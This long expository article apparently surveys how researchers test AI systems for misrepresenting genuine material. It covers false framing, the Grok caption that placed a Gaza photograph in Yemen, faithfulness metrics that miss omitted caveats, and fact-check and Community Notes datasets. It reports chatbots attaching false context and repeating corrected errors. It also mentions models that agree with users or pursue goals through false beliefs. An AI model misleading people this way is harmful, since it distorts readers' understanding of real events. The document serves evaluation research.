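# Testing whether AI systems misrepresent genuine sources through misleading context

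## What it means to misrepresent genuine material

A genuine photograph, quotation or scientific study can still mislead people if someone gives it the wrong caption, cuts a qualification or cites it for something it does not show. AI systems now write captions, summaries and cited answers for a very large number of people, and people also ask them whether a picture or headline is what it seems. Researchers have begun to test how well AI systems do both tasks.

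In August 2025 Omar al-Qattaa, a photojournalist for the news agency AFP, photographed Mariam Dawwas, a severely underfed nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, where the picture came from. Grok answered that it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the photograph, was accused of spreading disinformation. Grok eventually acknowledged the error, then gave the Yemen answer again the next day. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral AI, also placed the picture in Yemen. The German broadcaster DW found that Grok had also misidentified a picture of another girl in Gaza, begging for food, as having been taken in Iraq in 2014.

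Al-Qattaa's photograph was unaltered, but Grok attached a false story to it. This is false framing, which means presenting genuine material so that it suggests something the material and its original context do not support. People also do this without AI. *Photo of Syrian girl holding baby's oxygen mask misrepresented online*, by Diaz and McCarthy, discusses a 2018 picture from near Damascus that social media users presented as a scene from Gaza.

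False framing differs from fabrication, where the quotation or study never existed, and from image manipulation, where someone has changed the picture. Fact-checkers use separate verdict labels for these. In schema.org, a shared vocabulary for tagging web pages, *DecontextualizedContent* covers unaltered images and video presented inaccurately, for instance with the wrong date or place. An image can be labeled both "missing context" and "original", but under *MediaManipulationRatingEnumeration* "original" contradicts "edited", "transformed" and "staged".

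Ordinary error is harder to distinguish from misrepresentation, since Grok's answer was, as far as anyone can tell, a mistake. An error misrepresents genuine material when it makes that material appear to support a wrong conclusion. If a summary gets a witness's age wrong by a year, the reader still comes away with what the article supports. Grok attached the wrong country to the photograph, so it presented a real child's hunger as evidence about a different war.

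### The forms it takes

False framing takes several forms. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026), a study of misleading public statements, defines most of them. The examples of misattribution, overstatement and miscitation below are invented.

- Wrong context assigns real material to the wrong event, place, time or person, as when people shared footage of a 2015 apartment fire as an Iranian attack on Dubai, a case from a list by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact.
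- Misleading omission leaves out information whose absence changes what a reader concludes, although every remaining statement is true: in an example from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, a headline and picture suggest a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article dwells on public concern that aggressive operations were hitting ordinary immigrants.
- Misattribution credits real words or actions to the wrong person or organisation, as if a newspaper printed a lobbyist's sentence as the minister's own.
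- Overstatement inflates the size, certainty or reach of a finding, so that a promising trial in mice becomes a cure for patients.
- A real source can also appear behind a claim it does not make: the study exists and the link works, but a survey of nurses' working hours stands as the reference for a statement about patient deaths.

*MMMMM* (2026) divides wrong context further, sorting mismatched pictures by whether the identity, event, place or time is wrong. Wrong context also seems to be common. In Duke Reporters' Lab's *MediaReview* (2022), fact-checkers had applied the "missing context" rating to 56% of their entries.

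One message can misrepresent genuine material in several ways at once. Yi discusses a post about poverty in the United States that gave accurate figures for changes in the Supplemental Poverty Measure, an official statistic, under Presidents Trump and Biden. The post implied that Trump's policies had reduced poverty and Biden's had raised it. It gave too little attention to the pandemic, the temporary relief programmes of those years and the choice of that particular measure.

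### Supported statements and misleading impressions

The poverty post shows that two questions need separate answers: whether the source supports (states or implies) each statement, and what impression the statements leave together.

| | The impression is not misleading | The impression is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports every statement | A summary gives a study's result together with its main limitation | The poverty post: accurate figures, unwarranted credit and blame |
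| The source leaves at least one statement unsupported | A summary adds that Paris is the capital of France, which is true but appears nowhere in the article | Grok's caption for the Gaza photograph |

The top right cell is the central problem for testing. A check that compares each statement in a text with the source can catch Grok's caption, provided the photograph's true origin is on record. It will also flag the harmless remark about Paris, but it has no evident basis for flagging the poverty post.

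Wrong captions can fall in either row. "This photograph shows a girl in Yemen" is a false statement about the photograph. If an editor instead prints the same photograph without a caption above an accurate article on hunger in Yemen, every sentence on the page is true, but the reader still comes away believing something false about the picture. Whether the source contradicts the caption also depends on what counts as the source. The image alone shows an emaciated child in a woman's arms, and as the technology ethicist Louis de Diesbach told Orsini and Mahieddine, such a picture could come from almost any country with a famine. Only the photographer's record of place and date rules out Yemen.

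Most existing tests measure other kinds of deception. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 50 benchmarks for deceptive output from language models by mechanism: fabrication, omission, and "pragmatic distortion", their term for technically true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. All 50 tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and three touched on pragmatic distortion, though none made it the main subject. The paper's explanation is that testing for omission requires specifying what a text should have included, and testing for distortion requires judging what its recipients would infer. The survey covers text models, so it leaves out most work on photographs, but the same explanation applies there.

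### Why selection alone is not misrepresentation

Every summary leaves things out, so omission alone doesn't make a text misleading. The standard account of how selection shapes understanding comes from communication research. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient in a text, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable, and a writer can make something salient through placement, repetition or a familiar symbol. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, in which civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the reason to condemn them, and American support for the other side was the solution.

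What a frame omits may guide readers as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the question described the first programme as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the question described the same programme as letting 400 people die, 22% preferred it.

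Neither version of that question misrepresents the estimates, and there is no obvious unframed version to judge them against. Entman describes the same problem with opinion polls. To decide which of several differently framed results shows what the public "really" thinks, people would first have to agree on which frame was the most accurate, fair and complete, and he considers the attempt futile.

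A machine-written summary can also be framed without misrepresenting its source. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compare two one-sentence summaries of a BBC story. A person wrote that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model wrote of a growing scandal over meat products. Both summaries can be compatible with the facts. Pastorino and Moosavi label the model's sentence "framed", meaning that it has an interpretive slant, not that it is false. They estimate that about 53% of the human-written summaries of political stories in the same collection are framed too, so treating framing alone as misrepresentation would count about half of that ordinary journalism as misrepresentation.

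### The interpretation gap

A better dividing line is the interpretation gap, the difference between what a presentation leads readers to conclude and what the full source supports. Yi defines misleadingness in nearly these terms, and adds that it does not matter whether the individual statements are literally true. On this view, a headline may leave out almost everything in an article and still be fair if the rest would not change readers' understanding of what happened, but leaving out a single condition can make it unfair.

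Li and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure. Call the preview that appears in a social media feed P (a headline and an image) and the full article C. A language model h stands in for the reader and writes down two interpretations:

U_p = h(P), from the preview alone
U_c = h(C), from the article

A model then compares them and labels the preview misleading if the discrepancy substantially shifts the perceived nature or implications of the event. Li and colleagues also had models rewrite misleading headlines with at most three additional words. In the free-form version, rewriting removed the misleading impression in 78% of cases, as judged by their own procedure. The new headlines still left out nearly the whole article, which is good evidence that the amount of omission was not what made the originals misleading.

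The two studies measure the gap against different things. Li and colleagues compare the preview with its own article, so a slanted headline over an equally slanted article shows no gap. Yi compares a message with the evidence that fact-checkers assembled. This can also reveal that the article itself is slanted, but the verdict then depends on the quality of the fact-check.

The gap also depends on which reader one assumes. An economist who remembers the pandemic relief programmes will not be misled by the poverty post, but someone scrolling past it on a phone may be. Entman treats salience as a product of text and reader together, so finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anybody. His example is a person with strong civil-liberties convictions, who might reject mandatory AIDS testing even when a survey question mentions only public health. Yi concedes that the labels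 in *RCMN* are reference judgements grounded in evidence, and that other readers may respond differently.

The concept is still useful despite this. Three human annotators agreed closely with the labels that Li and colleagues obtained, with a kappa of at least 0.81 (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). But Li and colleagues had already excluded every preview on which their two labelling models disagreed, so the figure is evidence that people agree on clear cases and very little evidence about disputed ones, where the choice of reader presumably matters most. Anyone building a test on the interpretation gap should specify which reader they mean. For news, a hurried person who sees only the headline seems a reasonable default, because people share most links on social media without opening them.

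### Detecting and producing

Tests of misleading context often mix the ability to detect someone else's misleading presentation with the ability to write a caption, summary or cited answer that does not mislead.

*Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, reports a Tow Center for Digital Journalism test of skills that detection requires. The center gave seven chatbots ten pictures by agency photojournalists and asked them to confirm that each was real and to identify details such as its location and date. Pastorino and Moosavi measure production by examining summaries that models wrote from an article. A model that does well at detection may not do well at production, or the reverse. When Li and colleagues told four open models exactly why a headline misled, the models repaired it 86% of the time on average in the free-form setting. The rate fell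 to 41% when the models first had to notice and explain the problem themselves.

In deployed products, the two abilities can fail in a single reply. People who asked Grok to check the origin of the Gaza photograph got an answer that was itself a false caption, which others then spread. Full Fact lists a similar case in which Grok said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv. An audit that records such replies only as "wrong answer" won't show that the system also added new false framing.

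Neither kind of test needs to establish intent. Shi and colleagues define deception by its effect, as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, and so avoid the question of whether a model has beliefs or intentions. In their example, a chatbot tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack accurate information, may have learned in training to agree with users, or may be pursuing a goal that the user's false belief would serve. The chatbot's claim and its relation to the clinical evidence are the same in all three cases. The cause matters when a developer chooses a remedy. Shi and colleagues expect changes to the training signal to help where the falsehood is a by-product of training, and think that a system pursuing a goal would need constraints on its objectives.

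## How faithfulness is scored, and what support checks leave out

Most research on AI-written summaries relies on faithfulness metrics, which automatically score how well a text agrees with its source, and doesn't measure what readers conclude from the summaries. Researchers developed these metrics because early neural summarizers often got facts wrong. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) cited studies that found inconsistencies in up to 30% of machine summaries. They called a summary factually consistent if it contains only statements that the source entails, meaning statements that must be true if the source is true. Later metrics have mostly kept this definition, which doesn't require a summary to include any particular information.

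### Entailment models

Kryściński and colleagues built FactCC, a model now mainly of historical interest. They had no large collection of labelled summaries to train it on, so they used a program to introduce errors into single sentences from news articles. The program swapped a name or number for another from the same article, changed a pronoun, or added or removed a "not". The researchers labelled the altered sentences as inconsistent with the article, and labelled as consistent both untouched sentences and paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back. They then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to read an article together with one sentence and judge whether the sentence was consistent with it. On 503 hand-labelled test examples, FactCC reached 74% accuracy, with both classes weighted equally. BERT scored about 52% when trained on existing entailment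 or fact-checking data instead.

None of these rules created an inconsistent example by removing a true statement. The program did delete words at random, but only to add noise, and it left the label unchanged.

AlignScore, from 2023, learned from 4.7 million examples covering seven kinds of language task. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe how it works. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the generated text into sentences. A model scores every sentence against every chunk, and AlignScore keeps each sentence's best result and averages:

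AlignScore = (1/m) × Σ_j max_i a(chunk_i, sentence_j)

Here m is the number of sentences, and a is the model's estimated probability that the chunk supports the sentence. Taking the maximum makes sense because a summary sentence often draws on one passage, which the rest of the article need not repeat. But it also means that a qualification elsewhere in the article doesn't affect the score. If the second chunk reports a result and the ninth explains why it may not hold, the sentence about the result gets its score from the second chunk.

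*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a checker that gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether each sentence is supported. A sentence passes if any one of the available documents supports it. The main advance was the training data. GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that supported a fact only in combination, then wove them into a document. With one sentence of a pair left out, the document no longer supported the fact. The resulting model, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy on a benchmark of ten datasets at one four-hundredth of the cost.

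The aim was to catch errors in mostly correct sentences. In one example, a summary reports that some airlines call weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the source accepted the weather excuse and rejected only the labour one. The sentence contains four atomic facts, and the source doesn't support the one about experts disagreeing on weather.

Entailment models are still in use. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) treated MiniCheck as the best factual consistency model of its size. They also describe how developers can use entailment models beyond testing, either to reward a language model during training for text the entailment model accepts or to steer it away from unsupported words as it writes. A language model trained this way may not learn to avoid errors that the entailment model misses.

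### Questions and atomic claims

Other metrics use question answering. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an article that says the Knicks beat the Rockets and a summary that says they beat the Bucks. The program selects a noun phrase from the summary, "the Bucks". One model turns it into a question, "Who did the Knicks beat?", and another answers from the article, "the Rockets". A third model scores how well the two answers match; here, they match poorly. QAFactEval averages these scores over all the questions, giving zero to any that can't be answered from the article.

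Every question comes from the summary. *QuestEval* (2021) had proposed a metric that also generated questions from the source and looked for answers in the summary. Fabbri and colleagues dropped this half because they thought it might confuse consistency with relevance. That is a reasonable choice for a consistency metric, but it removed the part that could detect what a summary left out.

Scores based on atomic claims use smaller units than sentences. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into short statements that each carry one piece of information, check each against a source, and report the share that the source supports. For a text with atomic claims a_1 to a_n and a source C:

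f = (1/n) × Σ_i s(a_i, C)

where s is 1 if C supports the claim and 0 otherwise. Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. A biography of 110 to 150 words contained roughly 26 to 41 atomic claims, and the ChatGPT of the time scored 58%.

The formula depends on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim is equally important, and pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because these assumptions hold fairly well there. They also state that the score measures precision and not recall, so a model that writes fewer facts may score higher.

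Researchers still use this approach in 2026. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, has the same two steps and assumptions. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) applied FActScore and three related methods (SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact) to summaries by people and by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The four methods differ in how finely they split claims and how they find evidence.

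### LLM judges and image-text similarity

The simplest method to set up is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade the summary. Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, gave models two graded examples and asked for a score from 1 (unfaithful) to 5 (faithful). On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories, scores from Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.66 with human judgements, where 1 would be perfect. QAFactEval reached 0.65 and FactCC 0.49. On one-sentence BBC summaries, the correlations were lower, at 0.47, 0.31 and 0.07 respectively.

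Model judges can also debate each other. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, told half of a group of judges to start from the view that a summary was faithful and the other half to start from the opposite view. The judges then debated for up to three rounds. On meeting summaries, balanced accuracy rose from 68% with a single judge to 75% with debate.

A judge that reads the whole summary alongside the whole article could notice a missing caveat, but whether it looks for one depends on its instructions. Lee and colleagues asked only whether the summary was faithful. In a follow-up task, they had the model repair bad summaries using a list of seven named error types and an "other" category. The named types did not include omission, though one of them, a wrong causal or temporal link between statements, does require looking beyond a single claim.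 Koupaee and colleagues kept the usual definition, under which a summary is faithful if the source entails it.

For pictures, the best-known automatic score is CLIPScore, from 2021. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web, which converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, v and c. The score depends on the angle between them. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula:

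CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

CLIPScore is convenient because it doesn't need a human-written caption for comparison, and *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still includes it among metrics for captions. But it measures whether words are compatible with pixels, which is a weaker test than whether the image supports the caption. "A malnourished girl in Gaza" and "a malnourished girl in Yemen" both describe what is visible in al-Qattaa's photograph, so there's little reason to expect CLIPScore to separate them reliably. *CLIPScore* (2021) reports relatively weak performance on news captions, which need knowledge of context.

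### What happens when a claim is deleted

If a text contains n atomic claims and the source supports all of them, its score is n/n = 1. Deleting any one claim leaves n − 1 claims, all still supported, so the score is (n − 1)/(n − 1) = 1. Further deletions also leave the score at 1, as long as at least one claim remains.

If the deleted claim was the qualification that kept readers from a wrong conclusion, the shorter text is misleading but still gets a perfect score. A more accurate entailment model would not help, because this argument already assumes that every verdict is correct.

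The argument holds whenever a score depends only on verdicts about the claims present and the verdict on one claim does not depend on the others. It therefore also applies to a strict rule that passes a summary only if every claim passes. QAFactEval has the same weakness, because deleting a claim from the summary also deletes the questions about it. AlignScore averages probabilities, so its score can change slightly after a deletion. The change reflects the model's confidence in the deleted sentence, which may be unrelated to how much readers needed that sentence.

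*MiniCheck* applies the same principle in its training data. For each claim that a document supports, it forms every possible combination of the claim's atomic facts and labels them all as supported. This is logically correct, because a source that implies "A and B" also implies "A". An entailment model that rejected "A" because "B" was missing would be wrong.

Deleting a supported claim does change the score if the text also contains an unsupported one. If nine of ten claims are supported, the score is 0.90, and deleting a supported claim lowers it to 8/9, or about 0.89. But the drop is the same whether the deleted claim was a vital caveat or the name of a journal.

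To escape a support check, a deletion must also remove a whole claim. If an editor cuts "in mice" from "the compound lowers blood pressure in mice", the remaining claim is broader, and a good entailment model should reject it unless the source supports it. Support checks can therefore catch many overstatements, but they fail when the deleted caveat was a separate claim, as it often is in news articles and scientific abstracts.

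### One study, scored three ways

A hypothetical study finds that a compound lowers blood pressure by 30% in mice and has no effect in human volunteers. A summary reads, "The compound lowered blood pressure in mice by 30%." It contains two atomic claims, that blood pressure fell in mice and that the fall was 30%. The source supports both, so the claim-support score is 2/2 = 1.

Recall of key facts instead measures the share of the source's key facts that the summary includes. If the key facts are the mouse result and the human result, the summary includes one of the two and scores 0.5.

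Researchers could measure the interpretation gap by asking readers how likely the compound is to lower blood pressure in people. If the average answer is 45% after reading the summary and 5% after reading the full article, the gap is 40 percentage points. Adding the human result to the summary might lower the first average to 7% and the gap to 2 points.

The table adds a third summary that omits the volunteers but gives the mouse result and eight details of the mouse experiment, such as the dose and number of animals. It also adds a longer list of ten facts for measuring recall, made up of the two results and the eight details. All the numbers are invented.

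| What the summary includes | Claim support | Recall of two key facts | Recall of ten facts | Interpretation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse result | 2/2 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/10 = 0.1 | 40 points |
| Mouse result and human result | 3/3 = 1 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/10 = 0.2 | 2 points |
| Mouse result and eight details | 10/10 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 9/10 = 0.9 | 40 points |

All three summaries get the same score for claim support. Recall of the two key facts identifies the fair one. But when recall is measured over ten equally weighted facts, the detailed but misleading summary scores far higher than the fair one. The longer checklist made the measure worse because the most important fact counted for only a tenth of the score.

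### What completeness measures need

The deletion argument applies only to support scores, not to all automatic scoring. Recall uses a list of facts that exists independently of the summary, so leaving out a listed fact lowers the score. A judge who reads the whole text can also look for missing qualifications if instructed to.

But they require the evaluator to decide which omitted facts matter. In the example, an evaluator could give the human result a weight of 6, the mouse result a weight of 3 and the eight details a combined weight of 1. The fair summary would then correctly rank above the detailed one, scoring 9/10 against 4/10. To set these weights, the evaluator would have to know beforehand that the human result was the important one.

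Measuring the interpretation gap also requires this decision. If researchers had asked whether the compound worked in mice, all three summaries would have shown almost no gap. Li and colleagues compare free-form interpretations, so they don't need to choose a question in advance, but they still face the same decision later, when a model has to judge whether the difference is substantial.

Evaluators would find it harder to agree on a list of essential facts in some fields than in others. For medical research, they could probably agree on a short list that includes whether the subjects were people and whether the treatment worked in them. For a political story, people with different views would write different lists and might consider each other's slanted.

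General ratings of content are a poor test of whether a summary misleads. Liu and colleagues had people rate summaries separately for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness on five-point scales. Human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness. This is evidence that good summaries contain more than supported sentences. But an uninformative summary need not mislead anyone, and a rater who didn't look for the volunteers might well give the detailed mouse summary a high rating.

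### Where the human labels come from

Researchers usually judge a metric by its agreement with human labels. An annotator reads an article and a summary, then marks the summary, or each sentence in it, as faithful or unfaithful. The work is slow, and annotators often disagree. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowdsourcing the labels, but agreement was too low, so they labelled the test data themselves. They cite an earlier study in which kappa reached 0.75 only with twelve annotations per example. Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check biographies claim by claim. On the biographies that two people checked, agreement was between 88% and 96%, depending on the model that wrote them.

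Some labels exclude omission by design. One dataset in SummaC, a widely used benchmark for consistency metrics, was annotated for several kinds of summary error, including omission. The original benchmark counted omissions as factual inconsistencies. Fabbri and colleagues relabelled those examples as consistent because the summaries were largely copied from their articles. This was correct under the entailment definition, but a metric that marked down a summary for a missing caveat would lose accuracy on the revised benchmark.

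Even the narrower question of support does not always have a yes-or-no answer. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where the answer depends on what the annotator knows. In one case, an article reported that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary reported that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Someone who follows golf will consider the summary supported, but someone who doesn't know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket may think the claim was invented.

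Ding and colleagues had two graduate students use a decision tree to label 2,044 sentences from 412 machine-written summaries. If the document did not support a sentence, the annotator searched the web and labeled the sentence "Out-Dependent" if outside knowledge supplied the missing support. Annotators labeled a sentence "Ambiguous" if different readings would put it in different classes. A second annotator reviewed each label, and five language models flagged possible errors in the clear-cut labels for further review.

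About 74% of the sentences were faithful, 15% were unfaithful, 9% were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. In an ordinary yes-or-no benchmark, annotators would have had to label the Out-Dependent sentences faithful or unfaithful based on their own knowledge or their sense of what a summary may add. There were more than half as many Out-Dependent sentences as unfaithful ones, so those choices could noticeably change a model's apparent error rate. Of the sentences GPT-5 wrote, 6% were unfaithful and 16% were either Out-Dependent or ambiguous.

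This scheme clears up an important source of disagreement about single sentences, but it has no label for a supported sentence that misleads because of what the sentences around it omit. A study by Koupaee and colleagues came closer to that problem. Professional linguists examined 770 sentences from meeting summaries and found 131 (17%) ambiguous, with a kappa of about 0.73. A third of these were ambiguous because of context, a category that includes correct information presented out of its original context. Their example is an article reporting good evidence that medical cannabis helps with chronic pain and some other conditions, but limited or no convincing evidence for depression, headaches and epilepsy. The summary mentioned only the "limited or no convincing evidence that it works". A reader would probably believe that the drug had failed in general, so "ambiguous" seems too mild a label.

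*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether annotators apply the rule that one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. If a three-sentence summary has one unsupported sentence, the strict rule gives the summary its lowest sentence score, 0, while averaging gives it 0.67. An annotator with a good overall impression may still mark the summary as faithful.

Few benchmarks have human labels for both the whole summary and its parts, so Zhang and colleagues used five open language models to score each sentence of about 22,000 summaries from four benchmarks. They then compared each summary's existing label with the minimum and the average of its sentence scores. The average correlated better with the labels than the minimum did for all five judges on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. On HaluEval, the largest benchmark, the best judge's correlation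 was 0.47 using the average and 0.39 using the minimum.

The two benchmarks with unanimous results, HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, are weak evidence about human annotators. Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as the annotator for HaluEval. In AggreFact-Other, automatic splitting broke up many texts so badly that a human checker could not give a clear verdict on 54% of the sampled sentences.

The manual review is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues looked at summaries labelled "faithful" in which each of the five judges had flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful. They checked 78 sentences that every judge had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Summaries labelled "faithful" clearly can contain real errors, but how often they do is much less certain, because the share of them that all five judges flagged ranged from 2% to 40% across the benchmarks.

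The pattern also appeared inside single sentences. Zhang and colleagues took about 10,000 sentences with human labels from two datasets and split each into roughly five atomic claims. For every judge on both datasets, the average of a sentence's claim scores matched its human label better than the minimum did. Judge errors could explain some of this. If a judge independently rejects one supported claim in ten, a fully supported sentence with five claims will have all five accepted, as the strict rule requires, only 59% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore inspected ten suspicious sentences from each dataset by hand, and confirmed a real error in four from one dataset and five from the other.

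Several of the confirmed errors would change a reader's conclusion. One sentence stated that the United States might take military action regardless of how certain meetings turned out, but the source described one more attempt to restore inspections first. Another stated that a city would provide a 10.4-acre parcel of land for housing, when the source reported only a recommendation. Human annotators had marked both sentences as faithful. Researchers who choose the metric that agrees best with such labels may favour one that gives a sentence a high score despite a single decisive error, because the rest of the sentence is correct.

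## Collections of posts flagged by fact-checkers and readers

Researchers have also studied false framing in large collections of public posts flagged as misleading by professional fact-checkers or by volunteers on X who write corrections to other users' posts. These collections show which techniques people use and how often misleading posts rely on an authentic picture or an accurate figure.

### Pictures in professional fact-checks

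*AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) covers 135,838 English-language fact-checks from 166 websites. Google led the project, which included several fact-checking organisations. Its 83 trained raters recorded what part pictures played in each false claim, assuming the fact-check was correct. By the end of data collection in November 2023, about 80% of claims depended on an image, video or audio recording.

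For images, the raters distinguished changes to the picture itself from "context manipulation", a false claim about what a picture shows, where it came from or what kind of thing it is. One post, for example, presented the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore as a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya. Context manipulation was the most common technique throughout the period, even though AI-generated images, which were rare until spring 2023, rose sharply that year.

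Some context manipulations use pictures that are not genuine. If someone edits a picture as a joke and someone else reposts it as real, Dufour and colleagues count the repost as context manipulation, because it misleads by leaving out that the picture was a joke. In most context manipulations, the false description was also written on the image itself, so the scene was often authentic but the file had been altered. About 40% of context manipulations didn't fit any of the subcategories, such as wrong date, place or identity.

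### Pictures that X users flagged

In Community Notes, X's volunteer system, contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading and rate each other's notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. By June 2026, 1,408,000 users had written or rated at least one note, according to an updated version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) found that only 8.3% of notes from the first four years met the standard for display. A 2023 post by Donald Trump with his police mugshot received 90 notes, and X displayed none of them.

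Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation*, collected 26,979 posts with images and notes, dating from January 2021 to January 2026. The posts are in English (about 59%), Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, French, German and Hebrew. The researchers removed notes that raters had found unhelpful and notes that defended the post. They did not remove notes still waiting for enough ratings, so a post could be included because of one volunteer's note.

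They then merged earlier classifications of misleading images and revised the result as they labelled real posts. The final version has 25 mechanisms in nine groups, including a small group for "other" cases:

| Group | How the post misleads |
|---|---|
| Mismatch | It gives a real picture the wrong event, place, time or person |
| Slanted | It identifies the picture correctly but draws a misleading conclusion from it |
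| Decorative | The text misleads, and the picture plays no part |
| Fake image | The picture is AI-generated, forged or staged |
| Manipulated image | Someone has edited a real picture |
| Textual claim | The picture consists mainly of a false written statement |
| Unreliable source | The picture shows content from a satirical, fake or untrustworthy source |
| Denied authenticity | It calls a genuine picture fake |

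The categories "mismatch" and "slanted" are the closest to false framing. In a mismatch post from 2025, a user wrote "Yemen is READY!" above a picture of a military parade held in September 2023. In a slanted post, a user shared a headline about app stores blocking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in Italy and other countries, but wrote that it was now banned on "ALL" Apple and Google devices.

The categories are hard to apply consistently. Two researchers who had helped design them independently labelled about 100 posts. They agreed on the broad way in which the picture misled for 65.2% of the 92 posts they could compare, and on the specific mechanism for 56.8% of a set of 37. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement.

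An AI model, Qwen3.5 27B, labelled the full collection. It first classified the type of image and the emotions the poster seemed to want to provoke. It was then given the note as well, and separated misinformation from advertisements, scams and other content. For the misinformation, it extracted the topic and message and described how the picture related to the text. Finally, it decided whether the picture helped to mislead, then chose a group and, if the group was subdivided, a specific mechanism. Because the model could read the note, this procedure tested only whether it could classify a problem that had already been identified.

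The model chose the same group as a human annotator 49.1% of the time. Borenstein and colleagues describe this as comparable to the agreement between humans, but it is 16 percentage points lower. In a second check, the researchers mixed the model's labels with random ones, judged whether each label was correct, and accepted 79.3% of the model's. This figure is probably higher partly because many posts fit more than one label, and it is easier to accept a reasonable label than to choose the same one independently. Accuracy was 89% for "slanted" and 86% for "mismatch", but only 38% for a subtype of slanted post that misrepresents a picture's relevance to some other event. Each of these three figures is based on fewer than ten posts.

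Slanted posts were the most common group, with more than 7,000 cases, followed by decorative pictures and mismatches. Mismatches were especially common in posts about war and other conflict. A test that checks posts against a photograph's original record can catch a wrong place or date, but it would miss the largest group because slanted posts get those details right.

Some of the 7,000 cases contain false claims, though, rather than true statements that mislead. One subtype of "slanted" covers scientific errors and conspiracy theories, including the many Japanese posts that claim to predict earthquakes. An ordinary fact-check could reject the false claim in such a post, and the poster may have made up the map.

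*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) provides more direct evidence that readers flag posts whose central claim is true. It studied posts that X users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Among the displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true, 37.4% objected to framing, missing context, outdated information or side details without disputing the central claim. The study's percentages imply that only about 150 posts were both judged true and had a displayed note, and an AI model classified the notes. Still, a yes-or-no verdict on the central claim would have missed such objections.

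### Why the two sources differ

Borenstein and colleagues also applied their categories and model to 3,629 cases from AMMeBa, where mismatch was the most common group, mainly because of pictures assigned to the wrong event or person. Since the categories were the same, the difference must come from how people selected the cases, what information the model received or how well it labelled each set.

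According to research cited by Wack and Warren, fact-checkers' criteria for choosing claims include whether a claim can be checked and whether evidence is available. Wrong captions suit this work well, because an earlier copy of the photograph can prove that it shows something else. Almost every fact-check in AMMeBa that mentioned a reverse image search reported a successful one, which Dufour and colleagues think is partly because fact-checkers leave out failed searches. It usually takes more argument to show that a correctly labelled picture supports a weaker conclusion than the one the post draws, and the verdict is easier to dispute.

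Community Notes writers can flag a post as "a misrepresentation or missing important context", an option listed alongside factual errors and altered pictures on the form reproduced in *Request a Note* (2025). Each note responds to a particular post, whereas a fact-check may address a more general claim. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues examined 400 posts and their notes by hand for *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025). Note writers more often added missing context or challenged the credibility of a claim's source when the claim was not part of a broader narrative or conspiracy theory.

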